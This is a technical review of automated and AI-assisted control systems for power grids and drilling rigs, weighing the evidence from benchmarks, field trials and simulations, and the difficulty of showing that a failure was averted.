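In *Power Grid Topology Control*, Han, Xu and Hill (2026) argue that operators underuse topology changes. These changes use existing breakers, many of which can withstand tens of thousands of operations. Switching can affect flows across the whole network, whereas changes to generation tend to have a more local effect.

Choosing a setting is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A substation typically has two busbars, heavy conductors to which its lines, generators and loads connect. If each of its *d* connections can go to either busbar, there are 2^(d−1) different arrangements, because moving every connection to the opposite busbar makes no electrical difference. Six connections allow 32 arrangements and twelve allow 2,048. Twenty substations with six connections each allow 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Not all of these are usable,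 but no computer could simulate more than a tiny fraction of them in five minutes.

Taking one action at a time sharply reduces the number of options, but sequences of actions increase it again. A small test grid with 14 substations has 219 topology actions, few enough to simulate one by one, but more than ten million sequences of three actions.

*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that limits which actions it considers and uses "rollout", which means simulating what would follow from each action before choosing one. The test network has 118 buses, or connection points, and 186 lines. In earlier simulations, the team collected 907 substation arrangements that had relieved stressed networks. During operation, the controller considers only those at the ends of overloaded lines and at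 the six substations with the most connections.

It also tries some new arrangements nearby that put only one to three connections on the second busbar. For a substation with twelve connections, this cuts the possibilities from 2,048 to 298. Finally, it adds at most three line openings, using the quick multipliers to choose ones predicted to leave every other line within its limit.

The controller simulates each candidate over the next ten minutes with a full power-flow model. It measures the stress on the network at each step as:

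stress = 200 · Σ w · (ρ − 1)² − Σ (1 − ρ)²

Here ρ is a line's loading as a fraction of its limit. The first sum covers overloaded lines, and the weight w rises from 1 to 4 as a line gets closer to disconnecting. The second sum covers the other lines and rewards spare capacity. The controller takes the worst stress in the ten minutes and adds small penalties for curtailment and, when the network is uncongested, for redispatch. The curtailment penalty is at most 0.05, about the same as for one line at 101.6% of its limit, so the controller will curtail a great deal of wind and solar power to avoid a small overload.

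It starts with the best single action and adds actions in other regions if they lower the total further. It can also adjust generators, batteries and curtailment using an optimisation program, which doesn't need a list of candidates because these settings vary continuously.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network benchmark

Krame Kadurha and colleagues built their controller for the 2026 edition of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that researchers at RTE helped to create. In these competitions, software operates a simulated grid through changing demand, weather, maintenance and sudden outages. A scenario ends early if the grid collapses or the software orders an impossible action. Each 2026 scenario covers one week in five-minute steps, and a simulated opponent disconnects lines without warning.

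Scores run from −100 to 100. Operating cost, including the cost of any blackout, counts for 80% of the score, and use of the available renewable energy counts for 20%. A controller that does nothing scores 0 on cost. A score of 64 therefore does not mean the controller succeeded 64% of the time.

The benchmark tolerates overloads much more than the French grid that Straub and colleagues model. A line in the benchmark can run at up to twice its limit for 15 minutes before it disconnects. In the French model, flows must stay within the limit in normal operation. A line may exceed it briefly after an incident, and Straub and colleagues give the example of 15 megawatts for one minute. The controller uses the benchmark's tolerance and starts its full search only when it forecasts a line at 130% of its limit or more. On the French grid, a controller in normal operation would have to act before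 the line passed 100%.

In the final test, the controller completed 189 of 208 scenarios and scored 64.39. In the earlier validation round, it completed fewer scenarios, 184 of 208, but scored higher, at 72.93. The team does not yet know why. The controller made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and the slowest took 10.2 seconds.

The team also ran 764 scenarios of its own, removing one part of the controller at a time. The complete controller finished 706, compared with 152 when no action was taken. An optimisation program that RTE had published finished only 70 on its own, mostly because it ordered changes that the generators could not make. Within the controller, which simulates the program's proposals before applying them, the same program was the most valuable part, and removing it cut the total from 706 to 631. This is good evidence for simulating actions first.

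Another part of the design would be a bad idea on a real grid. Under the benchmark's rules, the opponent cancels an attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there is already out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever loading allows. This cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. Disconnecting lines does not stop a storm from damaging others, and leaving three out of service uses up the redundancy that N-1 security is meant to preserve. Without the tactic, the controller still finished 679 scenarios with about three attacks in each, so most of its success does not depend on the tactic.

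Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried using machine learning to suggest actions, to rank them, and to choose them directly. None of the three uses gave a measurable improvement, and the version that chose actions directly got worse with training. They caution that this applies to the models they tried, not to machine learning in general. All of these results come from simulations of a single network.

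### A decision tree that outperformed its teacher

Engineers can see why a controller that simulates its options chose one of them, but they usually cannot see why a neural network made its choice. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) addressed this problem on the 14-substation test grid. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, recorded its choices whenever a line exceeded 85% of its limit, and trained a decision tree to copy those choices. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with 100 possible outcomes, so an engineer can read all of it.

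In tests on 100 new episodes of up to three weeks each, taking no action lasted the full period in 3 episodes, the neural network in 37, and the tree in 59. The tree's better result is surprising because it is a copy of the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network had not finished learning and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation. If so, part of the improvement may come from removing the randomness. A fairer comparison would use a network that always took its highest-ranked action.

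The tree is simple partly because the task is small. For 89.6% of the recorded samples, its upper levels lead to a single action, rearranging one substation. This rule may work well on this grid but be useless on a larger one. The tree relies mainly on how the substations are connected and much less on line loads, so it could also choose the wrong action when the layout is familiar but the power flows are not.

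The tree did not always operate safely, even in episodes it completed. In one, a line briefly went above 120% of its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend separate safety checks and a conservative fallback before any real use. They suggest the tree could advise a human operator, though they tested it only in simulation.

### Closed-loop control in France

RTE's zonal controllers, called NAZA, operate in closed loop on the real grid. According to Parisot, each covers around ten substations on the 63- and 90-kilovolt networks, where many wind and solar farms connect. The controllers use model predictive control, the method that Straub and colleagues simulated, and follow targets from RTE's central optimisation. They mainly curtail renewable output for short periods when a local network has more power than it can carry. *Projects for digital flexibilities to optimize the existing and future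 physical infrastructure* (2026) compares NAZA with Connect & Manage, a Japanese programme that also uses automatic curtailment to fit more renewable power onto existing local grids.

*Développement d'un réseau électrique intelligent* (2025), from the French energy regulator CRE, counts 3 of these controllers at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024. It sets RTE targets of 10 more a year in 2025 and 2026 and 15 more a year in 2027 and 2028, which would bring the total to 65.

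Wind and solar farms rarely all produce at full power at the same time, so a network built for that moment would stand partly idle for most of the year. RTE therefore builds less, curtails some output and compensates the producers. RTE estimates that this policy made room for 18 gigawatts of new generation between 2021 and 2024 without new construction. It avoided about €1.8 billion of investment, while the curtailment cost about €15 million a year.

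These figures cover the whole policy, and NAZA is only one way of carrying it out. They also do not show how many overloads the controllers relieved, how often they curtailed more than necessary, or how they performed after an unexpected fault. The rollout is good evidence that RTE trusts the controllers enough to keep installing them, but weaker evidence of how well they prevent failures.

A controller can curtail only generators that accept remote commands. Most small solar installations on low-voltage networks lack remote control. On the network of Enedis, France's main distribution operator, their capacity grew from 5.5 gigawatts in 2021 to 11.5 in 2024. CRE reports that some places no longer have enough controllable generation to clear the overloads. In 2025 the network operators began paying for remedies, including control devices for owners who volunteered.

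Enedis also has its own curtailment project, Reflex, and the regulator gave both companies until January 2026 to make it compatible with NAZA. The controllers need working communications. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems* (Giraud, Bonhomme and Rahmoun, 2026) describes how RTE tests how the controllers handle telecommunication failures by linking simulators of the grid, the communications network and the controller.

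### Voltage control in Jiangsu and falling wires in California

Grid Mind is a reinforcement-learning agent for controlling voltage. Its developers connected a prototype to the control centre of the State Grid utility in Jiangsu, China. Every five minutes it received a snapshot of the grid, and in under a second it produced settings intended to bring voltages into range and reduce losses without overloading any line. In the developers' main tests, a simulator calculated the effect of those settings on real snapshots. These tests were more realistic than a benchmark because the agent had to handle the measurements and operating conditions of a working grid. But they don't show that the agent can run voltage control unattended, since a simulator shares many of the assumptions used to train the agent.

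Falling-conductor protection, which San Diego Gas & Electric uses in California, is a borderline case. When an overhead wire breaks, the voltages on either side of the break change in a recognisable way. Sensors along the circuit take synchronised measurements many times a second, and a controller uses them to locate the break and open the breakers around it. A wire nine metres up takes about 1.4 seconds to fall, so the system has time to cut the power before the wire reaches dry grass.

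The equipment has already failed by then, and the fixed logic makes the system a form of protection. But the system acts before the event it prevents, a live wire reaching the ground, which is unusually easy to forecast because gravity makes it nearly certain. The system does not change a setpoint or choose from a list of remedies. Customers on the disconnected section lose power, even if the detection was false.

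### Repairing a simulated grid with a language model

GridDebugAgent, a grid-diagnosis agent by Rojas and colleagues, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fixed rules first classify the problem as an overload, a voltage outside its range, or a network for which the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The language model then proposes a remedy, such as changing a generator's setpoint or switching a line. Ordinary power-flow software applies the change to the simulated network, recalculates the power flow, and returns the result to the model. This repeats until no violations remain or the agent reaches its limit of 50 rounds.

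In a worked example on a 14-bus network, a user asks the agent to disconnect a line and report any problems. The software finds two voltages at 1.07 and 1.09 times the normal value, above the limit of 1.05. The agent lowers two generator setpoints to 1.05, runs the calculation again, and finds no violations. It then reports that the line outage had caused the high voltages.

That explanation is almost certainly wrong. In another example in the same paper, the same network has every line in service, and the same two voltages are already at 1.07 and 1.09. The power-flow software could confirm that the repair had worked, but nothing checked the agent's explanation of the cause. An engineer who believed it might look for a fault on the wrong piece of equipment.

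The agent repaired 17 of 39 cases, with fewer repairs on the larger networks. It repaired 8 of 13 cases on the 14-bus network, 6 of 13 on the 30-bus network and 3 of 13 on the 57-bus network. On the larger networks, it needed many more steps and often reached the step limit. A language model that could propose only one action, with no simulator to test it first, repaired 3 of the 39 cases.

A case counted as repaired if the calculation reached a solution with no violations. The available actions included cutting customers' load, so the repair rate does not distinguish between a harmless adjustment and a partial blackout. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to what newer models could do with the same tools.

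### What operators use now

Most automatic systems in everyday use are simpler than these agents. They run in closed loop, but they respond to measurements and make little or no use of forecasts. They include relays, remedial action schemes, and the generators and batteries that adjust their output to hold the grid's frequency steady. By the end of 2024, RTE had certified 689 megawatts of batteries for the fastest frequency reserve, more than the 486 megawatts France needs.

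Control rooms commonly use forecasting software, usually to advise operators. The software simulates the loss of each major component or, as in the Belgian demonstrator, recommends voltage settings, and an operator decides what to do. Redispatch also still depends largely on planning by people and markets. Of the automatic systems described here, the French zonal controllers come closest to a predictive remediation agent in regular closed-loop service. They use explicit physical models and constraints, and control small areas with a limited set of actions.

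Congestion is likely to grow. Most French redispatch in 2024 supported electricity exchanges with other European countries rather than relieving congestion within France. RTE expects total redispatch to rise from about 2 terawatt-hours that year to as much as 8 in 2035, at a cost of around €500 million a year. Without network reinforcement, it projects 35 to 40 terawatt-hours. Countries such as Germany rely mainly on gas and coal plants for redispatch, but France has few of them, so RTE will need to adjust the output of many more wind and solar farms.

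## Changing settings on a drilling rig

A drilling rig has far fewer controls than a power grid. An agent can change the rotary speed, the pump rate, the weight on the bit and the speed at which the drill string moves up or down, and in an emergency it can close the well. The main difficulty is that most failures begin deep in the well, perhaps kilometres from the sensors and the machines that the agent controls. The time available to respond also varies widely. Stick-slip repeats every few seconds, a kick grows over minutes, and rock cuttings may take hours to trap the pipe.

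### Stick-slip

Rock resists a stationary bit more than a turning one. When the bit catches, the drive at the surface keeps turning and winds up the drill string like a spring. Once the torque overcomes the friction, the string unwinds and spins the bit much faster than the drive. The bit then slows and may catch again. *Soft Torque Rotary System Reduces Drillstring Failures* (Javanmardi and Gaspard, 1992) describes a Shell well in Mobile Bay, Alabama, where the bit reached 300 revolutions a minute while the drive turned at 50. The string failed, at a cost of about $7.5 million. JPT cites industry statistics that link 20% to 30% of all downhole failures to harmful vibration and similar drilling dynamics.

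Apkarian and Noll (2020), in *Boundary feedback control of an anti-stable wave equation*, use this formula for the torque that the rock exerts on the bit:

T = W · R · [μ_c + (μ_s − μ_c) · e^(−kω)]

W is the weight on bit, R is the bit's radius, and ω is its rotation speed. The friction coefficient falls from μ_s at a standstill (0.8 in the examples) towards μ_c at high speed (0.5), and k sets how quickly it falls. In one example, with a weight of 146 kilonewtons, the torque is about 23,600 newton-metres at a standstill and 18,000 at 95 revolutions a minute. If the bit catches, the drive has to supply the extra 5,600 newton-metres. On a string 1,172 metres long, that takes about 1.1 extra turns of twist, which the drive winds in about 0.7 seconds.

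Falling friction also makes small disturbances grow. If the bit slows slightly, friction rises and slows it further. The rate at which friction changes with speed is proportional to the weight on bit, and doubling the speed from 95 to 190 revolutions a minute cuts that rate by 63%. Drillers have traditionally reduced the weight and raised the speed, but Andersen, Forrester and Creegan, of the equipment maker NOV, call this inefficient and warn that it can make the string vibrate sideways. Javanmardi and Gaspard wrote that speed and weight have little influence on stick-slip. They were describing bits that stalled because of bends and tight spots in the hole, which the friction formula leaves out, so both accounts may be right for different wells.

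A regular, growing swing in surface torque usually precedes stick-slip. Machine-learning models can also estimate its severity from sequences of surface measurements, but JPT's *Combined ML- and Physics-Based Techniques Achieve Real-Time Stick/Slip Mitigation* notes that they tend to work only on similar wells in the same field. *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (2026) addresses this by training models to predict a stick-slip index on wells unlike those in their training data.

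### Absorbing the waves

A sudden change in torque at the bit travels up the drill string as a twisting wave. In Apkarian and Noll's model, the wave moves at about 3,150 metres a second and climbs 1,172 metres in 0.37 seconds. A conventional drive holds its speed constant regardless of torque, so it acts like a fixed end and reflects the wave back down, where it can stall the bit again.

Torque feedback makes the drive yield to the wave. The drive slows a little when the torque rises and speeds up when it falls:

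change in speed = −(change in torque) / Z

Z is the stiffness of the drive's response. The height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is:

r = (Z − ζ) / (Z + ζ)

Here ζ is the impedance of the pipe, which measures how strongly it resists a passing wave. It depends on the pipe's stiffness and inertia, and is about 300 newton-metre-seconds for the pipe that Apkarian and Noll model. With a very stiff drive, r is close to 1 and the drive reflects nearly the whole wave. With Z at 600, r is one-third. A wave's energy is proportional to the square of its height, so the drive reflects one-ninth of the energy and absorbs the rest. With Z at 300, it absorbs all of the energy. A softer drive reflects waves again, but with the torque reversed.

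Matching the drive to the drill string makes the rotary speed unsteady. At a perfect match, the drive slows by about 32 revolutions a minute for every extra 1,000 newton-metres of torque. Hart Energy warns that sweeping through a range of speeds can set off resonances, and that the resulting sideways vibration often damages tools more than stick-slip does. NOV's system therefore reflects part of each wave and lets the vibration die down over several passes. For this to work, the drive has to remove more energy in each cycle than the falling friction at the bit adds.

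The system needs little new equipment. Shell's version uses the current in the drive motor as a measure of torque, so it needs no torque sensor on the rig floor. The system must be tuned for each size of pipe, however. If a crew switched to thinner pipe with a third of the ζ and didn't retune a drive that had absorbed waves completely, the drive would reflect them at half their height. *Analysis and funnel control for nonlinear drill strings* (2026) also warns that small changes in control parameters can destabilise drilling.

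### Evidence that it works

In Mobile Bay, Shell switched its system on and off while drilling a directional well. The motor current swung between 280 and 535 amps with the system off and between 400 and 480 amps with it on, a reduction in the swing of about 69%. This shows that the system changed the torque at the surface, but not necessarily the motion of the bit, because a drive that was much too soft would show almost no torque swing while reflecting every wave. Javanmardi and Gaspard also credit the system with eliminating expensive string failures on that well, but one well without a failure is weak evidence.

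Andersen and colleagues describe a North Sea well where the crew drilled for 39 hours with severe stick-slip, averaging 19 metres an hour. The crew then ran NOV's system continuously, and over the next 24 hours the bit turned smoothly and drilling averaged 21 metres an hour. The two periods covered different stretches of rock, so differences in the rock may explain part of the improvement.

Two accounts of a later system, which absorbs waves over a wider range of frequencies, come closer to measuring damage. *Minimising Torsional Vibration Due to Stick Slip Using Z Technology* (Nordin, Looi and colleagues, 2021) describes a Malaysian field where exploration wells had needed four to seven trips to change the bit or other equipment in a single section. Three later wells with the system had the highest drilling speeds in the field, but the abstract gives no trip count for them. Precision Drilling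 (2022) reports that the system cut stick-slip by more than half on two wells in Texas, with no tool failures. Even without the system, two wells in a row would avoid failure 64% of the time if tools normally failed on one well in five.

### Surface loops and downhole loops

A change made at the surface reaches the bit after a wave travels down the drill string. If the controller measures only at the surface, a wave must first travel up from the bit, so the response to an event there takes two trips along the string. That delay is 0.74 seconds for a string of 1,172 metres and about 3.2 seconds for one of 5,000 metres. Torque feedback therefore arrives too late to prevent the first stall, but it can keep one stall from turning into a repeating cycle.

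It cannot counter faster vibrations. In high-frequency torsional oscillation, the lower part of the string twists back and forth 50 or more times a second, or at least 37 times in those 0.74 seconds. JPT describes a mechanical remedy, a tool near the bit that isolates the equipment above it from the vibration.

Downhole measurements can take even longer to reach a surface controller. If a tool sends five bits a second as pressure pulses in the mud, a ten-bit vibration reading takes two seconds to send. The pulses then take another three or four seconds to climb 5,000 metres. The reading may also have to wait its turn, because vibration data shares the channel with measurements of the rock. Surface sensors can't fully replace downhole ones, because some sideways vibration dies out before it reaches the surface.

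Wired drill pipe removes much of this delay. Hart Energy describes an offshore well where a surface system used pressure readings from wired pipe to control flow and pressure while drilling through a shallow layer of gas-bearing sand.

A downhole control loop doesn't have to send data to the surface and wait for a command. In a rib-steering tool, sensors measure the direction of the hole, and the tool corrects it by pushing ribs against the wall. The tool reacts quickly but has little control over the rest of the operation, and cannot stop the pumps, lift the drill string or close the well.

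| Failure | Early sign | Main remedy | Time available | Where the loop runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency oscillation | Downhole vibration | Isolator tool | Milliseconds | Downhole |
| Stick-slip | Regular swings in surface torque | Rotary speed, weight on bit | Seconds | Surface |
| Kick | More mud leaving the well than entering | Back-pressure, or closing the well | Seconds to minutes | Surface |
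| Pipe stuck in cuttings | Rising friction or pump pressure | Pump rate, rotation, drilling speed, pipe movement | Minutes to hours | Surface |

### Stuck pipe

A bit that drills an 8½-inch hole at 20 metres an hour produces about 0.7 cubic metres of rock an hour, all of which the mud has to carry away. In a steeply inclined hole, a cutting falls only a few centimetres before it reaches the low side, where the mud moves slowly and cuttings collect in a bed. When the crew moves the drill string, the thick joints between pipes push into the bed and can pile it up until it fills the gap around the pipe. This is called a pack-off, and it blocks the mud and can grip the string. Pipe can also stick without cuttings, for example when mud pressure holds it against the wall beside porous rock.

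Poor hole cleaning makes the pipe harder to drag, which changes the hook load, and harder to turn, which raises the torque. It also narrows the gap around the pipe, which raises the pump pressure. Cayeux and colleagues express each of these effects as a separate friction factor, because a cuttings bed may affect lifting and turning differently. The factor for flow should equal 1 in a clean hole. A higher value suggests an obstruction, and a lower one suggests that the hole is wider than planned.

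These factors go out of date quickly. The software can measure sliding friction properly only when the crew moves the pipe with the bit off the bottom. During drilling, cuttings keep building up while the software relies mainly on pressure.

Each remedy for a buildup of cuttings can cause another problem. Pumping faster carries more rock but raises the pressure in the well. Rotating the string stirs cuttings back into the flow but may cause vibration. Drilling more slowly produces less rock but leaves the open hole unsupported for longer, and the walls may start to collapse. The strongest remedy is reciprocation, in which the rig moves the string up and down while pumping and rotating, but it interrupts drilling, and moving the string too fast can cause dangerous pressure changes.

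Cayeux and colleagues' software handles these conflicts by searching over weight on bit, rotary speed and pump rate. It rejects any combination that its models predict would buckle the string, leave a cuttings bed, overload the mud with cuttings, take the well outside its pressure range or exceed the pump's limit. It then picks the remaining combination that drills fastest. Normally it changes one setting at a time, by a limited step. If no such change is acceptable, it tries changing several settings together, then taking larger steps. It therefore allows more sudden changes when conditions are most constrained, so the accuracy of its models matters more then.

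### Fault detection, isolation and recovery

Engineers often divide fault handling into three tasks. Detection establishes that something is abnormal, isolation identifies the cause, and recovery returns the process to normal. Cayeux and colleagues add mitigation between detection and recovery, because a pipe can become stuck before the software has identified why it is dragging.

| Fault | First response | Recovery |
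|---|---|---|
| Hook load too high or too low | Move the string the opposite way until the bit moves | Reciprocate |
| Torque too high | Stop rotation, unwind the string, lift the bit | Move the string without rotation, restart rotation in steps, then reciprocate |
| Pump pressure too high | Reduce the pump rate to a preset value, lift the bit if it is on bottom | Find a safe pump rate, then reciprocate to wear away the blockage |

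The pressure response includes some isolation. After reducing the pump rate, the software measures how the pressure reacts, then either calculates a rate that is safe with the blockage in place or stops the pumps. But the pressure sensor is usually at the surface, and a blockage inside the pipe raises its reading too, although this would not endanger the rock. Readings from the bottom of the well could help to distinguish this from a blockage outside the pipe, but mud pulses would transmit them too slowly to rely on.

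A sudden rise in the weight on bit may likewise mean that the bit has hit a harder layer of rock, or that it has passed the point where extra weight stops increasing the drilling speed. If the rock is harder, the software has to re-estimate the rock's strength and reduce the target drilling speed. If the bit has passed that point, the software's description of the rock is still valid, and it only has to correct its estimate of where the point is. Both cases call for an immediate cap on the weight, so the software can apply one before it knows the cause.

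If recovery fails, the system puts the rig into a safe mode and hands control to the driller.

### A driller as the fallback

This handover is central to the question that Cayeux and colleagues set out to answer, which is whether drilling can be autonomous, safe and efficient if a person can step in when automatic recovery fails. Their system has to decide when to drill, when to clean the hole and when to stop and measure. It uses a Markov decision process, a method for choosing a series of actions whose results are uncertain. In simplified form, the expected cost of being in a state s and taking action a is:

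U(s) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s′)

C is the time the current step takes, including the expected delay from incidents. P is the probability that the action leads to a new state s′, and U(s′) is the expected time from there to the end of the section. The software looks for the policy that minimizes U.

A state consists of the depth and six friction values, a true value and the software's estimate for each of sliding, rotation and flow. The true values are unknown, so the software represents each as a probability distribution that widens with time since the last measurement. The software can drill at full speed or add 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds to each metre. Adding 40 seconds slows drilling from 20 metres an hour to about 16. The software can also reciprocate the pipe or run a friction test, which involves lifting and lowering the pipe without rotation.

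A friction test takes time away from drilling and can itself get the pipe stuck. It can still save time overall by improving the friction estimate, which the software uses to set its alarm limits. If the estimate is too low, harmless readings trigger alarms that interrupt drilling, while an estimate that is too high lets the hole deteriorate without an alarm. The cost function penalises both errors, which favours accurate estimates.

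Cayeux and colleagues obtained the probabilities by running a detailed simulator of the same well for five days, which produced ten complete sections and about 100 examples of each action. They then tested the system on a virtual rig, which linked the simulator to an industrial drilling control system. The well was 1,300 metres deep, with an 8½-inch section that ended at an inclination of 60°.

In the published examples, the software changed its plan for good reasons. It chose to reciprocate when the true sliding friction was probably higher than the estimate, and kept drilling when the two matched. In another pair of cases with the same average friction, it added a friction test in the case with greater uncertainty.

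These examples are better evidence for the decision method than for its safety. The well was easy. Cuttings were not a particular problem, and greater friction in the flow barely changed the pump pressure, so pack-offs and fractured rock had little influence on the decisions. The results include no incident count and no comparison with a human driller or a simpler rule. The examples also don't test whether a driller could take over in time. Real sensors would also add noise.

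The system does not cover tripping (running the string into the well or pulling it out), although the stuck pipe in the test by Montes and colleagues happened during a trip. It also excludes well control, managed pressure drilling, steering and cementing, and it does not yet detect or reduce vibration. It therefore directly addresses only one of the three failures discussed here, stuck pipe.

### Kicks

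A kick gets worse by itself if the fluid entering the well is gas. Mud pressure at 300 metres is about a tenth of that at 3,000, so a litre of gas that rises between those depths expands to roughly ten litres. The expanding gas pushes mud out of the well, which lowers the pressure below and lets in more gas.

The main sign that fluid is entering the well from the rock is that more mud flows out than in. If the pumps send down 2,000 litres a minute and 2,200 return, about 200 litres a minute are entering. At that rate, a five-minute response lets in 1,000 litres, compared with 200 for a one-minute response. Starting the pumps or moving the pipe can also change the flow and set off a false alarm.

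Automated well control takes over the tasks that a driller would normally carry out. Atchison and Dunphy, in *Engineering, simulator testing help to integrate automated well control*, describe a system from the Aberdeen company Safe Influx. The operator and the drilling contractor first agree on an influx rate that should trigger a response, and the driller enters it. Oilfield Technology's *Rig trial of integration of MPD and automated well control technology completed* gives the sequence that follows:

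1. Raise or lower the string so that a plain length of pipe, not a thick joint, lies across the blowout preventer. Drillers call this spacing out.
2. Stop the top drive.
3. Stop the mud pumps.
4. Close the blowout preventer, the stack of heavy valves that seals the well.

The driller does not need to do anything but can intervene at any point. This is closer to protection than to predictive remediation, because a fixed sequence starts after the software has detected an influx. The sequence starts too late to prevent the kick, but it can prevent a blowout if the blowout preventer seals, which the one on Deepwater Horizon failed to do.

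Managed pressure drilling can act earlier and more gently. It seals the top of the gap around the pipe and uses an adjustable valve to keep back-pressure on the mud. Partly closing the valve raises the pressure at the bottom of the well much faster than switching to heavier mud. The system can stop a small influx and circulate it out of the well. *The Integration of Managed Pressure Drilling MPD and Automated Well Control Technology* describes a combined design in which the pressure system handles any influx within its limits and signals the well-control system to shut in the well if an influx exceeds those limits.

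Most of the published evidence shows that the sequence works on demand. According to Net Zero Technology Centre's *Safe Influx achieves a successful field trial of Automated Well Control technology* (2019), the system detected an influx and completed the whole sequence on a conventional land rig on 8 October 2019. The centre helped fund the system. A later rig trial tested the system in combination with managed pressure drilling.

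*Automated Well Control Value Proposition* (2024), a set of slides from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, lists a Safety Integrity Level 2 rating for automated well control. For a safety function that rarely has to act, this means a calculated chance of failure below one in 100 each time it is needed. The figure comes from engineering analysis, not a count of real kicks. The slides list downhole data only as a future input, so the system detects an influx from surface measurements.

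BP is working on predicting kicks as well as responding to them. In JPT's *BP Optimizes ‘On the Go’ Using Automated Drilling Through MPD*, Ann Davies, who heads BP's wells division, said that the company's early-detection algorithms are about 90% accurate. This could mean that they catch 90% of kicks or that 90% of their alarms are correct, which are very different achievements when kicks are rare. A false alarm that shuts in the well is expensive because drilling stops and the string sits still while cuttings settle around it.

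### Field trials of autonomous drilling

The best-known trial took place on Equinor's Peregrino C platform off Brazil. SLB (2024) reports that its software drilled 99% of a 2,695.5-metre section in autonomous mode. The rig drilled 1,100 metres of the section within 24 hours. One program handled the pipe and sequenced the equipment, another controlled drilling at the bottom of the hole, and a third planned the path and adjusted the steering. Drilling speed rose by 60% over a five-well programme, which would cut the time spent drilling a given distance by 37.5%.

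The 99% is a share of distance, and the remaining 1% is about 27 metres. If people took over only when conditions became difficult, they could have made all the most important decisions in those 27 metres.

JPT's *SLB Celebrates a 99% Autonomously Drilled Well Section for Equinor* also covers a deployment in Kuwait, where a 16-inch section was drilled 92% faster than the field average. The crew moved from direct control to supervision, checking automated decisions and intervening when necessary. A field average is a loose comparison because it can include older equipment, different crews and harder rock.

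SLB's 12-well campaign in 2024 provided a better comparison. According to JPT's *New Papers Show Automated, Autonomous Drilling Systems Headed in Right Direction*, the system drilled the first two wells with 85% autonomy, and SLB then challenged human operators to beat it. Autonomous mode was 25% faster than advisory mode and 48% faster than manual drilling. These figures imply that advisory mode was about 18% faster than manual drilling, so part of the gain came from the software's advice, even when a person carried it out. The system also needed far fewer interventions. However, the operators were trying to beat the software on speed, not on the number of failures.

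The same article reports that Halliburton's platform drilled an average of 20% faster than human-led operations in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico.

JPT's *Adaptive Drilling Application Uses AI To Enhance On-Bottom Drilling Performance* (2020), written by NOV staff, compares three wells in the Marcellus Shale, where software set the weight on bit and rotary speed in closed-loop mode, with one benchmark well. One of the three reached the benchmark's depth in 51 hours of drilling instead of 68. The wells targeted the same rock and used the same crew and mostly the same equipment, which makes the comparison fairer than one against a field average, but the single benchmark well may have been unusually slow.

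In deep water, the evidence is mainly about whether the systems work together. JPT's *Global Deepwater Drilling Project Derives Drilling Parameters With AI Application* describes the first use of autonomous drilling in deep water, on a drillship designed for water up to 12,000 feet (about 3,700 metres) deep. The AI system exchanged control smoothly with two other automation systems on board. In October 2025, BP combined automated drilling with managed pressure drilling in 7,000 feet of water at its Atlantis field in the Gulf of Mexico. Davies said the technology performed reliably on its first run and drilled "without operational surprises", which is the closest any of these accounts of autonomous drilling comes to a failure count. Davies described full closed-loop automation as a future goal.

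Speed is the usual measure because rigs are expensive and drilling time is easy to record. NOV, whose automation platform runs on more than 150 rigs, also reports results as the time between drilling one length of pipe and the next. But faster drilling is not evidence of fewer failures, because it can result either from less vibration, which also protects the bit, or from producing cuttings faster than the mud can remove them. Even a real improvement in safety may not last. Andersen and colleagues present their stick-slip system as a way to put more weight on the bit before vibration begins. If a crew or an agent uses all the extra margin to drill harder, speed increases but the failure rate may stay the same.

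## Showing that a failure was averted

An agent averts a failure when its action prevents one that would otherwise have happened. Showing this requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the action. Statisticians call the second the counterfactual, and it can't be observed. Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) describe the same difficulty in machine servicing in *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*. A company sees how often a machine failed under the maintenance it received, but not how often it would have failed with more or less maintenance.

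Suppose an agent reduces the load on a transformer after a warning, and the transformer keeps running. The action may have worked, or the warning may have been false. The transformer may also have been in danger, but something else prevented a failure, such as a cool night or an operator who had already moved load elsewhere. The log looks the same in each case, with a high score, a changed setting and no failure.

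An agent can also postpone a failure instead of averting it. Reducing the load may keep a worn transformer running through the month, but it may still fail in the spring, so any claim to have averted a failure needs to state the period it covers. Limiting the damage from a failure is also different from averting it, for example when switches isolate a broken line so that most customers keep their power.

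### One hundred warnings and no failures

Suppose an agent acts on 100 warnings and no failure follows. If 18% of the warnings were right, as with the transformer detector described earlier, and nothing else would have prevented the failures, the agent averted 18 of them. If 2% were right, it averted two. A supplier could advertise 100 successful interventions in either case. But if each intervention was a load reduction costing $20,000, averting each failure would have cost about $111,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second.

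The clean record practically rules out the possibility that 18% of the warnings were right and the action did nothing, because about 18 failures would then have followed. But if only 2% were right, a useless action would still produce a clean record about 13% of the time. An action that prevents 80% of failures would produce one 67% of the time if 2% of the warnings were right, but only 3% of the time if 18% were. A clean record is therefore more likely with bad warnings than with good ones, and an operator can't interpret it without a separate estimate of how many warnings were right.

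### How success spoils the training data

Engineers retrain predictors as equipment and conditions change, and the new data include the effects of the agent's own actions. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), Liley, Emerson and colleagues compare this to flu vaccination. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new assessment based on the later data suggests nobody needs the vaccine.

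Suppose 100 transformers a year show the same precursor, and 40 of them would fail if nobody acted. The agent acts on any risk above 25%, and its action prevents 80% of failures, so eight transformers fail in its first year. A model retrained on that year's data estimates the risk at 8%, so the agent does nothing the next year and 40 transformers fail. Retraining on those failures raises the estimate back to 40%, and the cycle repeats. Failures average 24 a year, three times as many as if the engineers had never retrained the model.

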